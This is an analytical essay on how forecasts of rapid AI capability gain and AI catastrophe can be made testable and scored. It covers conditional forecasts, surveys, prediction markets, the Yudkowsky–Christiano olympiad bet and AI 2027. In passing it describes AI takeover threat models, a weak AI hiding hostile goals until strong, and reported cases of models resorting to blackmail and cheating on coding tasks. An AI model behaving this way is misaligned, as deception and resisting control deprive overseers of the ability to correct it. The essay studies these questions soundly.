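The claim "If AGI comes, takeoff will be fast" has the same problem, and its condition has no deadline. Until AGI comes, nobody can score a forecaster who gives the claim 95% against one who gives it 5%. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that prediction markets have to refund everybody's money when a condition doesn't come true. The condition is also vague, so if an AI that many people called AGI arrived and no takeoff followed, a supporter could say that it had not been AGI after all.

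The forecasts that drew the most attention in late 2026 were conditional. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano now gives a one in three chance that, on the current trajectory, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. If world output then soon doubled within a single year, the takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's 2018 test, because there would have been no time for a four-year doubling first.

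A reader who puts the chance of no slowdown at 70% can turn these into unconditional probabilities of 25 to 46% and 23%, plus whatever the slowdown case adds. Lifland and colleagues want companies and governments to slow down, and if that happens, nobody can tell whether their forecast was right. That is a good reason to state the condition, but they also need other forecasts that we can check whether or not there is a slowdown.

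*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) contains dated, unconditional forecasts. Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They would still need to agree on how to tell whether an AI is more competent than any expert.

Conditional forecasts remain useful. Sarma and colleagues recommend them to governments because an official can't tell from a bare 20% whether a particular policy would change the odds. But even when the condition is met and the result follows, the condition may not have caused it. In Alexander's example, a bad economy could help the Democrats win an election and then continue, so their victory would predict a bad economy without causing it. Similarly, a surge of investment could pay for both automated AI research and millions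 of robots. If the robots then doubled output, the forecast would come true without any feedback loop in AI research.

### Long chains of probabilities

Some forecasts multiply many more than two probabilities. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10 and 45%. The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. The paper divides the path to AGI into ten steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

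| Step by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Doing one person's work costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Good robots become cheap and plentiful | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
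| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

One objection is that a long enough chain of steps makes any outcome look unlikely. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%. Small errors also compound, so if the true probability of every step in a ten-step chain is a tenth higher than the estimate, such as 66% instead of 60%, the final probability should be 2.6 times as high. The same method can make AGI look likely if someone lists ten independent routes to it, gives each an 80% chance of failure, and concludes that there is an 89% chance that at least one succeeds.

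Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise the objection themselves, writing that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They say the method goes wrong if it leaves out alternative routes or if the estimates aren't truly conditional on the earlier steps. They think they avoided both errors, because their steps are general enough to cover many kinds of AI and they adjusted their estimates to assume the earlier steps had succeeded. For example, in a world on its way to transformative AGI, they expect much faster construction of chip factories, but also a higher risk of war and regulation.

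Their result is fairly robust. If we remove all five ways in which progress could be derailed, the answer rises only to 1.1%. The middle estimates, for costs, robots and production, are the most open to dispute. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are pessimistic about AI rapidly speeding up progress in hardware, whereas a believer in rapid capability gain expects AI to make all of these steps much easier once it has learned to do research. If we raise those three estimates to 60%, 90% and 80% and leave the rest alone, the total becomes about 4%. If we also raise the first two estimates in the table to 90%, it becomes 13%. A reader can therefore get above 10% only by rejecting half of the table, and would be relying on the theory in dispute to do so.

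The 0.4% is also not a probability of rapid capability gain. An AI far more intelligent than any human would not meet the contest's definition if it cost $1,000 an hour to run or had no robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for "superintelligent but expensive AGI" that warns people to slow down. Their forecast could therefore be right even if AI had passed from human level to far beyond it in a month.

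### How surveys and forecasting sites have asked

The 2023 survey that gave such different dates for automating all tasks and all occupations also included questions about rapid capability gain. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those contacted, though only about 300 saw each of the questions below. Respondents were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" exists, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

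| Question | Median answer, 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| Is the argument for an intelligence explosion broadly correct? | 41 to 60% |
| Will global technological progress be dramatically faster two years later? | 20% |
| Will AI be vastly better than humans two years later? | 10% |
| Will AI be vastly better than humans thirty years later? | 60% |

The first question presents an argument that, once AI does nearly all research, a feedback loop "could" make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. A respondent could judge the argument correct because this is possible, yet doubt that it will happen. This may partly explain why the first answer is so much higher than the next two, although those questions also set a shorter limit of two years. We therefore can't treat "about an even chance" as the researchers' probability of an intelligence explosion. The medians hardly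 changed between 2016 and 2023, even though the expected date of high-level machine intelligence became about fourteen years earlier.

The 10% is closer to a forecast of rapid capability gain, but it is still conditional on high-level machine intelligence arriving. The same survey gave a 50% chance of that happening by 2047. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 5% chance that it arrives by 2047 and that AI becomes vastly better than humans within two years of its arrival. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different groups of respondents, and those who expect high-level machine intelligence soon may also expect AI to improve faster.

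LEAP's more recent survey, *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's overall impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

Forecasting sites have asked directly about the speed of growth. Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) uses Christiano's test. In autumn 2025 its forecasters gave a 57% chance that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. At about the same time, *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (WilliamKiely, 2020) stood at 43% for any four-year doubling before 2050.

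These figures seem to conflict, because a slow takeoff by 2050 requires a four-year doubling by 2050 and so can't be more likely than that doubling. The groups of forecasters may have disagreed, but the figures are consistent if forecasters treated the 57% as conditional on output doubling that fast at all. A fast takeoff would then have the remaining 43% as its conditional probability, and its unconditional probability by 2050 would be 43% × 43%, or about 18%. That is much lower than the 43% a reader might take from the first question alone.

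*After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) is a forecasting question about the time from weak AGI to superintelligence. In October 2025 the estimate was 32.6 months. Metaculus forecasters then expected weak AGI in September 2027, which would put superintelligence in about June 2030, although medians can't strictly be added. The question is not due to be settled until 2200, and if superintelligence takes that long, the 332 forecasters are unlikely to live to see the result.

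In Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed, will the world* (2021), forecasters estimate how long before or after AGI world output will first be 25% above any earlier year. In early 2025 the median was about four years after AGI, but forecasters put a quarter of the probability on this happening at least a year and a half before AGI. They didn't agree on which would come first, which is also the main disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky.

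### A forecast written out in full

The forecast below uses the time between two milestones, since that comes closest to what the theory claims. The numbers are invented.

On 1 January 2027, a forecaster might give a 60% chance that at least one company will automate AI research by 31 December 2032. To count, AI systems must choose, run and interpret at least 99% of the company's research experiments without human changes for three months in a row, and its models must improve at least as fast as they did in the previous year. If that happens, the forecaster gives an 80% chance that no law, treaty or agreement among companies will halt the training of leading AI models for more than six months during the next two years. If there is no such halt, the forecaster gives a 40% chance that a single AI system will go far beyond human ability within those two years. In at least 45 of 50 fields, specialists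 who don't know which work is which must prefer what the system produces in a day to what a leading human team produces in a year. The 40% is the average of the 70% implied by the theory of rapid capability gain and the 10% implied by the slow view, because the forecaster thinks each is equally likely to be right. Both views give the same chances of automation and of a halt. The overall chance is 60% × 80% × 40%, or about 19%, ignoring the small chance of success despite a halt, and the last possible date for success is 31 December 2034. Supporters of the theory will name two referees, critics will name two, and those four will choose a fifth. The referees will choose the fields and tasks before the two years begin and keep the tasks secret. Companies may keep their evidence secret, but the referees will publish every verdict. If a company refuses them access, they will announce that they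 can't reach a verdict, and this won't count as a "no".

The test covers fifty fields because AI can be far ahead of people in mathematics while trailing them in other work. Because of its last paragraph, the forecast tests the theory as well as the forecaster, and we can work out in advance what the forecaster should conclude from each outcome.

| What happens | Overall forecast | Forecaster's belief in the theory, starting at 50% |
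| --- | --- | --- |
| Automation by 2032, then AI goes far beyond human ability within two years | came true | rises to 88% |
| Automation by 2032, no halt, and AI does not go that far within two years | failed | falls to 25% |
| Automation by 2032, then a halt | failed | stays at 50% |
| No automation by 2032 | failed | stays at 50% |

The 88%, for example, comes from a likelihood ratio of seven (70% ÷ 10%). If there is a halt, the forecaster still gets a bad score for the 19% but has no reason to trust the theory less. The forecaster could use a halt as an excuse, so the forecast defines one beforehand and gives it its own probability. If nobody automates AI research by 2032, the forecaster was probably too confident about the date, but has learned nothing about how fast AI would improve once its research was automated.

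The last two outcomes, a halt after automation (12%) and no automation (40%), have a combined probability of 52%. So even a carefully written forecast is slightly more likely than not to leave belief in the theory unchanged. If automation came at the end of 2032, supporters and critics might have to wait eight years for an answer. To learn something sooner, they would have to find events that the theory makes more or less likely before AI research is automated.

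## Does the theory predict anything before the final event?

Some critics doubt that supporters can name any such events. In a June 2023 essay on the website of his firm, a16z, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the fear of AI killing everyone unscientific. "What is the testable hypothesis?" he asked. "What would falsify the hypothesis?" He said the usual answer was that he couldn't prove it wouldn't happen.

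His own view is no easier to test. He wrote that AI has no goals and won't come alive any more than a toaster will, but he didn't say what an AI would have to do to prove him wrong.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make the charge in more detail in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI. Yudkowsky and Soares, colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that AIs trained by methods like today's will end up with preferences very different from ours and, once they are more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing what they want.

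Barnett and colleagues want the theory to make testable predictions about earlier systems, rather than requiring a hostile superintelligence as proof. They call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no such predictions. Barnett had already raised this with MIRI in an online discussion. As he understood it, several people at MIRI thought doom was more than 80% likely this century unless the world paused AI development, whereas he put it below 20%. He argued that anyone whose model justified such confidence should be able to use it to predict something new about the years before the catastrophe.

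In the essay, Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of fitting their theory to events after they happen. The book's online appendix lists cases of AI misbehaviour, including a model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say this is what we should expect if AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that all this behaviour is distinctly human and also rare. They add that millions of people use AIs every day without catching them plotting murder. Yudkowsky and Soares consider that weak evidence, because companies train chatbots to seem friendly whatever is going on inside them.

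Bostrom's *Superintelligence* described in 2014 how an AI might behave well while it was weak and turn on people once it was strong, so the idea isn't just an excuse invented after chatbots turned out to be friendly. But if both sides expected weak AIs to behave well, their good behaviour is weak evidence for either side.

The misbehaviour could be more informative, but if reports of it count in favour of the theory, a lack of reports would have counted against it. So if Yudkowsky and Soares cite the reports as support, they should accept that the theory was partly testable before superintelligence. But neither side wrote down beforehand how likely it thought such reports were, so each can now say they support its view.

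Defenders of the theory also point out that a prediction tests it only against a particular rival. People who warned about AI early on expected something very different from those who thought human-level AI was centuries away. But until superintelligence arrives, they may expect the same events as an optimist who also foresees it and thinks it will be friendly. In that case the optimist's view is just as hard to test. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats optimism as the scientific default, but it doesn't justify more than 80% confidence in either view.

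### When the end is easier to predict than the path

Yudkowsky's main defence is that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the steps. His 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of Garry Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky can't guess Kasparov's moves, but he expects Kasparov to win, and a draw or a loss would count against that prediction. Similarly, if a friend drives you to the airport through a strange city, you can predict where you will end up without knowing the turns.

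*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the same point with physics. Nobody can work out where each molecule of an ice cube will go in a glass of hot water, but the cube will almost certainly melt (passage quoted in Quirk, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*). According to Adler's review of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares call such predictions "easy calls" because the system ends up in the same state by almost any route. Their easy call about AI is that people who build a superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

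Some endpoints are clearly predictable in this way. But in each example we have good grounds for confidence, and we can also predict something about the path. If you drop 20 grams of ice at 0°C into 200 grams of water at 80°C, and no heat escapes, the physics that predicts melting also predicts that the water will be at about 72°C when half the ice has melted and about 65°C at the end. You can check the first figure with a thermometer before all the ice has melted.

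One commenter on the essay says we can predict that Kasparov will defeat ordinary masters because he has shown that he can. Another gives the example of pinball, where the ball ends up in the hole at the bottom without any intelligence. AI Impacts calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as one of the table's disks after twelve bounces. We still know where the ball will finish because the table slopes, which also makes the ball likely to move down at most points on its way.

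The slope is much less clear for AI. To predict the drive to the airport, Yudkowsky needs to know that his friend wants to get him there, plans well and knows the city. A superintelligence would plan well by definition, but Yudkowsky and Soares think its goals are practically impossible to predict. Their argument is closer to their example of a lottery ticket, which will almost certainly lose because almost every combination of numbers does. Likewise, if nearly all possible goals lead to disaster, the AI's goals probably will too.

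In a fair lottery, though, every combination is equally likely, whereas training does not pick goals at random, and developers are trying to steer it towards harmless ones. Barnett and colleagues use the analogy of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Most conceivable motives for sharing cookies aren't generous, but we don't conclude that the cookies are probably poisoned. However, we trust the coworker because we have long experience of coworkers, and nobody has experience of superintelligence. So the prediction depends on how training shapes an AI's goals, which is what the two sides disagree about.

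Barnett has also objected to comparisons with Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human player. Chess has two sides, and a win for one is a loss for the other. Applying the comparison to AI means assuming that all the AIs are on one side and all the people on the other, that the AIs want to win, and that winning means killing everyone rather than, say, becoming richer than us.

Even if the final event is predictable, supporters can't be expected to predict everything that comes before it, but they should be able to predict something. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the earth may not know its colour, but can say where to point a telescope next week to see it.

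### Declining to name a year

Yudkowsky and Soares count the date among the "hard calls", which they don't claim to be able to make. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the book's online supplement, their example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939. He had been the first to foresee nuclear chain reactions, but he couldn't have told the government that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years.

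They also point out how badly others have forecast technology. In 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew about two months later. In 2021, forecasters on Metaculus expected the first general AI in 2049. In 2022 they expected it in 2037, and in 2023 they expected it in 2033.

Szilard was right about a technology without knowing when it would arrive, but his theory made an early prediction that he could test. A chain reaction like the later one in Chicago needs atoms that release extra neutrons when they split. In March 1939, months before the warning, Szilard and Walter Zinn looked for those extra neutrons at Columbia University and found them. If they hadn't, there would have been much less reason to worry about a bomb. The equivalent test for rapid capability gain would measure how much each improvement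 in AI helps to produce the next.

Not knowing the year is also no reason to withhold a probability. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), the blogger Jotto999 criticised Yudkowsky for mocking Metaculus forecasters without publishing comparable forecasts of his own. One commenter replied that Yudkowsky gave no precise forecast because he didn't have enough information for one. Jotto999 answered that someone who is very uncertain should spread the probability over more years. Szilard, for example, could have given a 10% chance of a bomb within three years and 50% within ten.

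In December 2021 Yudkowsky acknowledged that his behaviour suggested a median date for AGI well before 2050, although he wrote that naming particular years was harmful and that he feared his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions. That commits him to a better than even chance of AGI by 2050, which we can score, but not to any claim about how fast AI will improve once AGI arrives.

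### What false alarms show

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (2024), Alexander argues that critics who treat the absence of a catastrophe as a failed prediction are mistaken. He imagines a doctor who warns a patient that 100 milligrams of an experimental drug may not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens with 250 milligrams and then 500. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Alexander thinks people make the same mistake when they dismiss warnings about the next AI model because earlier ones turned out to be safe.

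A false alarm should reduce trust in a theory more if the theory gave the event a higher probability. In another of his examples, one theory implies that each new weapon the United States sends to Ukraine has a 2% chance of provoking a Russian nuclear strike, and a rival theory implies no chance. If you start with equal confidence in both, three deliveries without a strike should lower your confidence in the first theory only to 48.5%. If the first theory had implied a 98% chance each time, a single delivery without a strike would lower your confidence in it to about 2%.

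People who said that each new model had a small chance of causing disaster have lost almost no credibility so far, while anyone who said that a particular model would probably cause one should have lost nearly all of theirs. Many warnings came without a probability, so we can't tell which group they belong in.

Alexander limits his argument to dangers that must arrive eventually and grow more likely as time passes. For example, every drug is toxic at some dose. But someone who predicts before every election that the winners will become dictators can't claim that this must happen eventually. Alexander thinks AI is like the drug, because he would be surprised if it still couldn't do anything dangerous in 2500.

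That may be right about AI's power in general, but it is less obvious that AI must at some point improve *rapidly*. Anyone who allows that it might never happen needs some idea of when to stop expecting it. If you are 99% sure that something will happen on one of the next 1,000 days, all equally likely, you should be down to about 50% after 990 days without it. There is no agreed range like this for AI, in either years or computing power.

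### Predicting that forecasts will fail

Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, suggested in the 2022 discussion that the view makes an early prediction. Yudkowsky thinks AI advances through separate inventions, each of which starts to work at a particular moment, and that AGI will be another. He should therefore expect more sudden jumps in ability than Christiano does, and expect forecasters to do rather badly at predicting progress on, say, fifty AI tasks over five years.

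An example with invented numbers shows how someone might score this. Forecasters give a range for each of fifty test scores, wide enough that they expect 80% of the results to fall inside. If progress is as smooth as they think, about 40 results should fall inside. Suppose that on Yudkowsky's view only about 30, or 60%, should. If the results are independent, 40 inside the ranges would favour the smooth view by about 97 to one, and 30 would favour the jumpy view by about 190 to one.

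In practice one new model could raise all fifty scores at once, so the evidence would be much weaker. Forecasts could also be too low because progress was steady but faster than expected, which would put most results above the forecast ranges without any jumps. The falling dates on Metaculus fit that explanation as well as they fit Yudkowsky's. A fair test would therefore also record how much of each five-year gain came from a single new model.

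Christiano had offered something similar in his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky. He thought Yudkowsky overestimated how often measurable trends break, and proposed that they pick some trends and compare probabilities. Yudkowsky replied that he too expected business as usual until near the end, so both of them would predict the near future by extending current trends. They eventually agreed on one bet, about the mathematical olympiad. If their forecasts for the next few years are the same, a few years of business as usual can't be evidence for one view over the other.

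### Scoring the 2008 debate afterwards

Yudkowsky also claimed in that exchange that events since his 2008 debate with Hanson had favored his side over Hanson's. The debate, which MIRI republished as a book in 2013, contained few dated probabilities. Several commenters on Jotto999's post who knew the debate well tried to judge who had been right.

| Disputed point | Who came out ahead by 2022 | Why |
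| --- | --- | --- |
| General methods or hand-built knowledge? | Yudkowsky, according to Christiano and Zack Davis | language models learned from ordinary text |
| How soon will AI matter? | Yudkowsky, according to Christiano and Kokotajlo | progress was much faster than Hanson expected |
| Will computer copies of human brains come before other human-level AI? | probably Yudkowsky, according to Christiano and Kokotajlo | nobody was close to copying a brain |
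| Can a small team overtake the world? | Hanson, according to Christiano and Kokotajlo; Oliver Habryka disagreed | AI projects were already costing billions of dollars |

On the first and clearest point, Hanson had predicted that AIs would be able to use CYC, a large hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before they could use random human writing. Davis said language models had pretty clearly falsified this.

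Christiano checked some of the estimates behind Hanson's expectation that human-level AI would take centuries. Hanson had asked researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability. Melanie Mitchell estimated that work on reasoning by analogy had come 5% of the way in twenty years. At that pace, reaching human ability would take 400 years. Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten of the letter puzzles used in analogy research, and it solved nine.

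The fourth point matters most for rapid capability gain. Christiano said that nine people taking over the world with AI looked even less likely in 2022 than in 2008. He thought the question now was whether a company worth $10 trillion could quickly grow to $300 trillion, which he considered a very different scenario. Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, replied that OpenAI had only about thirty people when it released GPT-2, and that small software teams often beat much larger ones. Christiano answered that even fewer people had worked on GPT-2 itself, but that the model was very far from taking over the world.

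Ten months later, Davis counted 290 listed contributors to GPT-4. Habryka accepted this as evidence against him and said he had become less confident in small teams over the past year, though he still expected some small teams to stay within twelve months of the leaders. Tetlock asks both camps to respond to evidence in this way, but neither side had specified in advance what size of team would count.

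They also disagreed about what Yudkowsky had predicted, and so about which event would have proved him right, even though the debate was already fourteen years old. Habryka thought an AI could kill nearly everyone with a cheap biological weapon, which wouldn't look like economic growth at all, and that this was close to what Yudkowsky had meant. Christiano thought Yudkowsky had clearly described an AI that becomes so good at research that it soon produces more than the rest of the world combined.

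Christiano judged Yudkowsky's view better overall. Kokotajlo said the verdict depended on how much weight each point deserved. Yudkowsky did better on how to build AI, while Hanson did better on whether one small project will get far ahead of everyone else.

### Why being less surprised is not a record

Davis, who had scored a point for Yudkowsky, warned against treating the exercise as a forecasting record. He wrote that explaining after an event why your view was "less surprised" isn't much harder than justifying the view in the first place. Measuring surprise would require the probabilities that Yudkowsky and Hanson gave beforehand, and their debate contained few.

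People can also mislead by choosing which predictions to count. Suppose two people disagree about twenty questions, and each has an even chance of being right on any one of them. Either person has a better than 99% chance of being right about at least five. A supporter of the theory could list only those five and seem to have a good record, and an opponent could do the same.

In April 2022, after Metaculus forecasters had moved their date for AGI about five years closer, Yudkowsky asked on Twitter whether it might be saner to predict what their forecast would be in three years. The date moved closer again within a month. Yudkowsky said his question had implied this and claimed "a successful advance prediction". Eli Tyre, another commenter, replied that if the date hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking, and everyone would probably have forgotten about it.

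A commenter called artifex added that the prediction was too easy to deserve much credit. The Metaculus date was so unstable that artifex gave an 80% chance of another five-year drop within the next three years. The date was 2036 in July 2022, rose to 2043 by September, and later fell to 2038, so a prediction of a large move in either direction would have been right.

Kokotajlo defended Yudkowsky on a narrower point, arguing that someone can reasonably believe their view of AGI is better than the Metaculus median without claiming a better forecasting record. Kokotajlo believed this about his own view. Jotto999 accepted the distinction and changed the post to say that Yudkowsky had "implied", rather than "claimed", a great record.

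Bensinger objected more broadly that nearly everything we know comes from past experience, so it would be foolish to ignore how well a view fits what has already happened. He also complained that people who refuse to credit Yudkowsky's vague successes are happy to cite his vague failures. Both objections seem right. Hanson's mistake about CYC is a reason for readers to change their minds a little. But readers who count vague successes as evidence have to count vague failures too, and neither can show how accurate someone's probabilities are.

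### Where early evidence could come from

MIRI's supporters make some claims that we could check before a catastrophe. *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's case, argues that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists. It also predicts that weak AIs will be superhuman in some fields and subhuman in others. Many people who expect a slow takeoff would agree with the second prediction, but the first is close to the theory's central claim.

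We can test the first prediction one field at a time, by measuring how long AI takes to go from mediocre to excellent human performance. In chess this took about thirty years, from a program that competed against amateurs in tournaments in 1967 to one that beat Kasparov in 1997. Christiano said in 2022 that Yudkowsky's expectation of a quick transition was "faring poorly across domains". But general-purpose AI has advanced a great deal since then, so anyone counting fairly would have to include the newer cases, and define "mediocre", "excellent" and "quick" before starting.

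| Part of the theory | What it predicts early on | How well this tests the theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General methods beat hand-built knowledge | success for systems that learn from raw data | poorly now, since both camps accept it |
| AI passes quickly through the human range | short gaps between mediocre and excellent performance | well, if someone fixes the fields and levels first |
| Abilities arrive in jumps | sudden gains and poor forecasts across many tasks | fairly well, but tasks may move together |
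| One small project gets far ahead | a growing lead for a small team | well; the evidence up to 2023 was mostly unfavourable |
| AI speeds up its own improvement | a rising effect of AI on AI research | well, if researchers can separate AI's share from money and staff |
| AIs have alien goals | strange behaviour in present systems | poorly, until each side says which behaviour it expects |
| Superintelligence kills everyone | nothing definite | not at all |

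Someone could be wrong about small teams but right about the feedback loop, because a huge company could also improve its AI very quickly.

The speed of the takeoff partly determines how much we can learn about the last two rows. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AIs can resist control in some situations but can't take over the world. They compare such AIs to Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. During those years people could see how the AIs behave and correct their faults. If that period lasts only a few weeks, few people will have time to study them.

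Yudkowsky and Soares don't think that a slow takeoff would save us. They compare AIs to dragons raised as slaves, which will roast their owners once fully grown, however long that takes. Barnett and colleagues reply that AIs have become much more controllable from one version to the next. If supporters of the theory expect this progress to continue until AIs can win, they should say so in advance. They then can't count either the progress or its absence as evidence for their view.

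## How have dated predictions of fast AI progress turned out?

Christiano and Yudkowsky's 2021 argument over takeoff produced one bet, on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. That deadline has passed. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid capability gain, in April 2025, and two AI researchers posted a list of predictions that December. Some of the dates in both have also passed.

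### The olympiad bet

The olympiad is a yearly contest for the best secondary-school mathematicians, with six problems split over two days and four and a half hours allowed each day. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would win gold under the same time limits. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano treated as 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in that period, with "hardest" defined by a rule that usually picks the sixth problem.

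Christiano had first thought that gold was much more than five years away. He raised his estimate of the chances after looking up old problems and medal cut-offs, because he saw that an AI with four attempts could get lucky and might meet one set of problems that suited it. Four correct solutions are sometimes enough for gold, and geometry and certain inequalities are easier for machines than for people.

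He also wrote down how an AI winning gold would change his forecasts. He might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because a win would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort than on smoothly scaling up models. He might also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Both increases would be smaller if the AI won without being able to solve the hardest problems.

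A forecaster's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Christiano put the chance of a hard takeoff at 30%, and gave an 8% chance to a gold medal that would raise his estimate to 50%. Four olympiads without a gold medal should therefore have lowered it only to about 28%, since 8% of 50% plus 92% of 28% is about 30%.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced that its experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's Alexander Wei said the company's model had worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and had written its proofs in ordinary language.

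Before the contest, Christiano had posted detailed terms for conceding on the page for Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to submit a single proof for each problem, with no partial credit. Nobody could adjust the system after seeing the questions. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. A commenter on the original bet reports that the market resolved to "yes", "with Paul confirming". The market's rules required only one of the two men to acknowledge the result.

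| Forecast | Probability | Outcome by the deadline | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky: gold | 16% | yes | 0.71 |
| Christiano: gold | 8% | yes | 0.85 |
| Christiano: hardest problem | 4% | no | 0.002 |

Yudkowsky won, but he too had thought gold unlikely, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One trader wrote in 2022 of betting the market down from 58% to 40%, which was still far closer to the truth than either man. (Superforecasters in a tournament that year gave lower odds than both.)

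The likelihood ratio is 16 ÷ 8, or 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky, which Christiano called "1 bit of epistemic credit". A reader who had thought their views equally likely would now give Yudkowsky's a 67% probability. One commenter thought this shift was far too large, since neither man had spent long on the question. Christiano largely agreed. He still considered the ratio a fair score for the two forecasts, but accepted that a few hours' thought about mathematics problems was an imperfect test of their wider views.

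It is harder to tell how much the medal changed Christiano's view of takeoff. His later estimate of a 40 to 50% chance of a fast takeoff came from calculations about economic growth. His timelines have shortened a lot, from a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040 to a one in three chance, given in late 2026, of superintelligence within a year, but much besides the olympiad happened between those estimates.

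### How much the medal taught

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that, by bad luck, the 2025 problems gave the new models almost no chance to show a new ability. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rated the difficulty of the five problems the models solved at 5 to 25. He rated the sixth at 50, a rating he had given to only two other olympiad problems since 2000. Google's Deep Think model had already solved a problem rated 30 from a US contest, and Google's specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 olympiad. Epoch AI did credit the new models with reliability, since each wrote five long proofs without a gap on its only try.

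This is convincing about what people learned in July 2025, but the bet compared the result with 2021 expectations, and most of the surprise had come before the contest. AlphaProof had solved four problems in 2024. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years was near the 90th percentile of his expectations.

The medal is weaker evidence about takeoff. Christiano had warned that the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on machine theorem proving and there was no trend to extend. The results since then also look fairly gradual. AI systems solved four problems in 2024 and five in 2025, and in 2026 several solved all six with a perfect score of 42, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026). A single leap from nothing to gold would have better supported Yudkowsky's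 picture of sudden jumps.

A forecast's score can also depend heavily on its deadline. Christiano's 4% for the hardest problem earned a nearly perfect Brier score, but if the bet had run for one more year, through the 2026 contest, his forecast would have scored 0.92, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

A sceptical forecast with no deadline can't be scored. After the 2025 medal, the mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Willison (2025), asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not." Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis since 1859, and the proof came sixteen months after Litt's remark, with the help of AI. Litt had added that the obstacles to AI research in mathematics might fall soon, so he wasn't exactly wrong, but a reader would hardly have guessed that a proof could come by the end of the following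 year.

### *AI 2027* and its grades

*AI 2027* tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's post on Astral Codex Ten, says that AI agents in the story improve gradually in 2025 and 2026 and that coding agents become far more useful in 2027. During 2027, OpenBrain's AIs go from fully automating its coding to superintelligence.

Eli Lifland, another co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they chose a detailed story because it offers specific hypotheses, even if any particular one is unlikely and a vague story would be more likely to come true. The table shows how some of those details have turned out.

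| Claim in the scenario or its model | Date | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults | mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year | late 2025 | about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | reached by October 2025 |
| Rivals are three to nine months behind | late 2025 | zero to two months |
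| China merges its AI projects and makes them a priority | mid-2026 | no sign of it by August |
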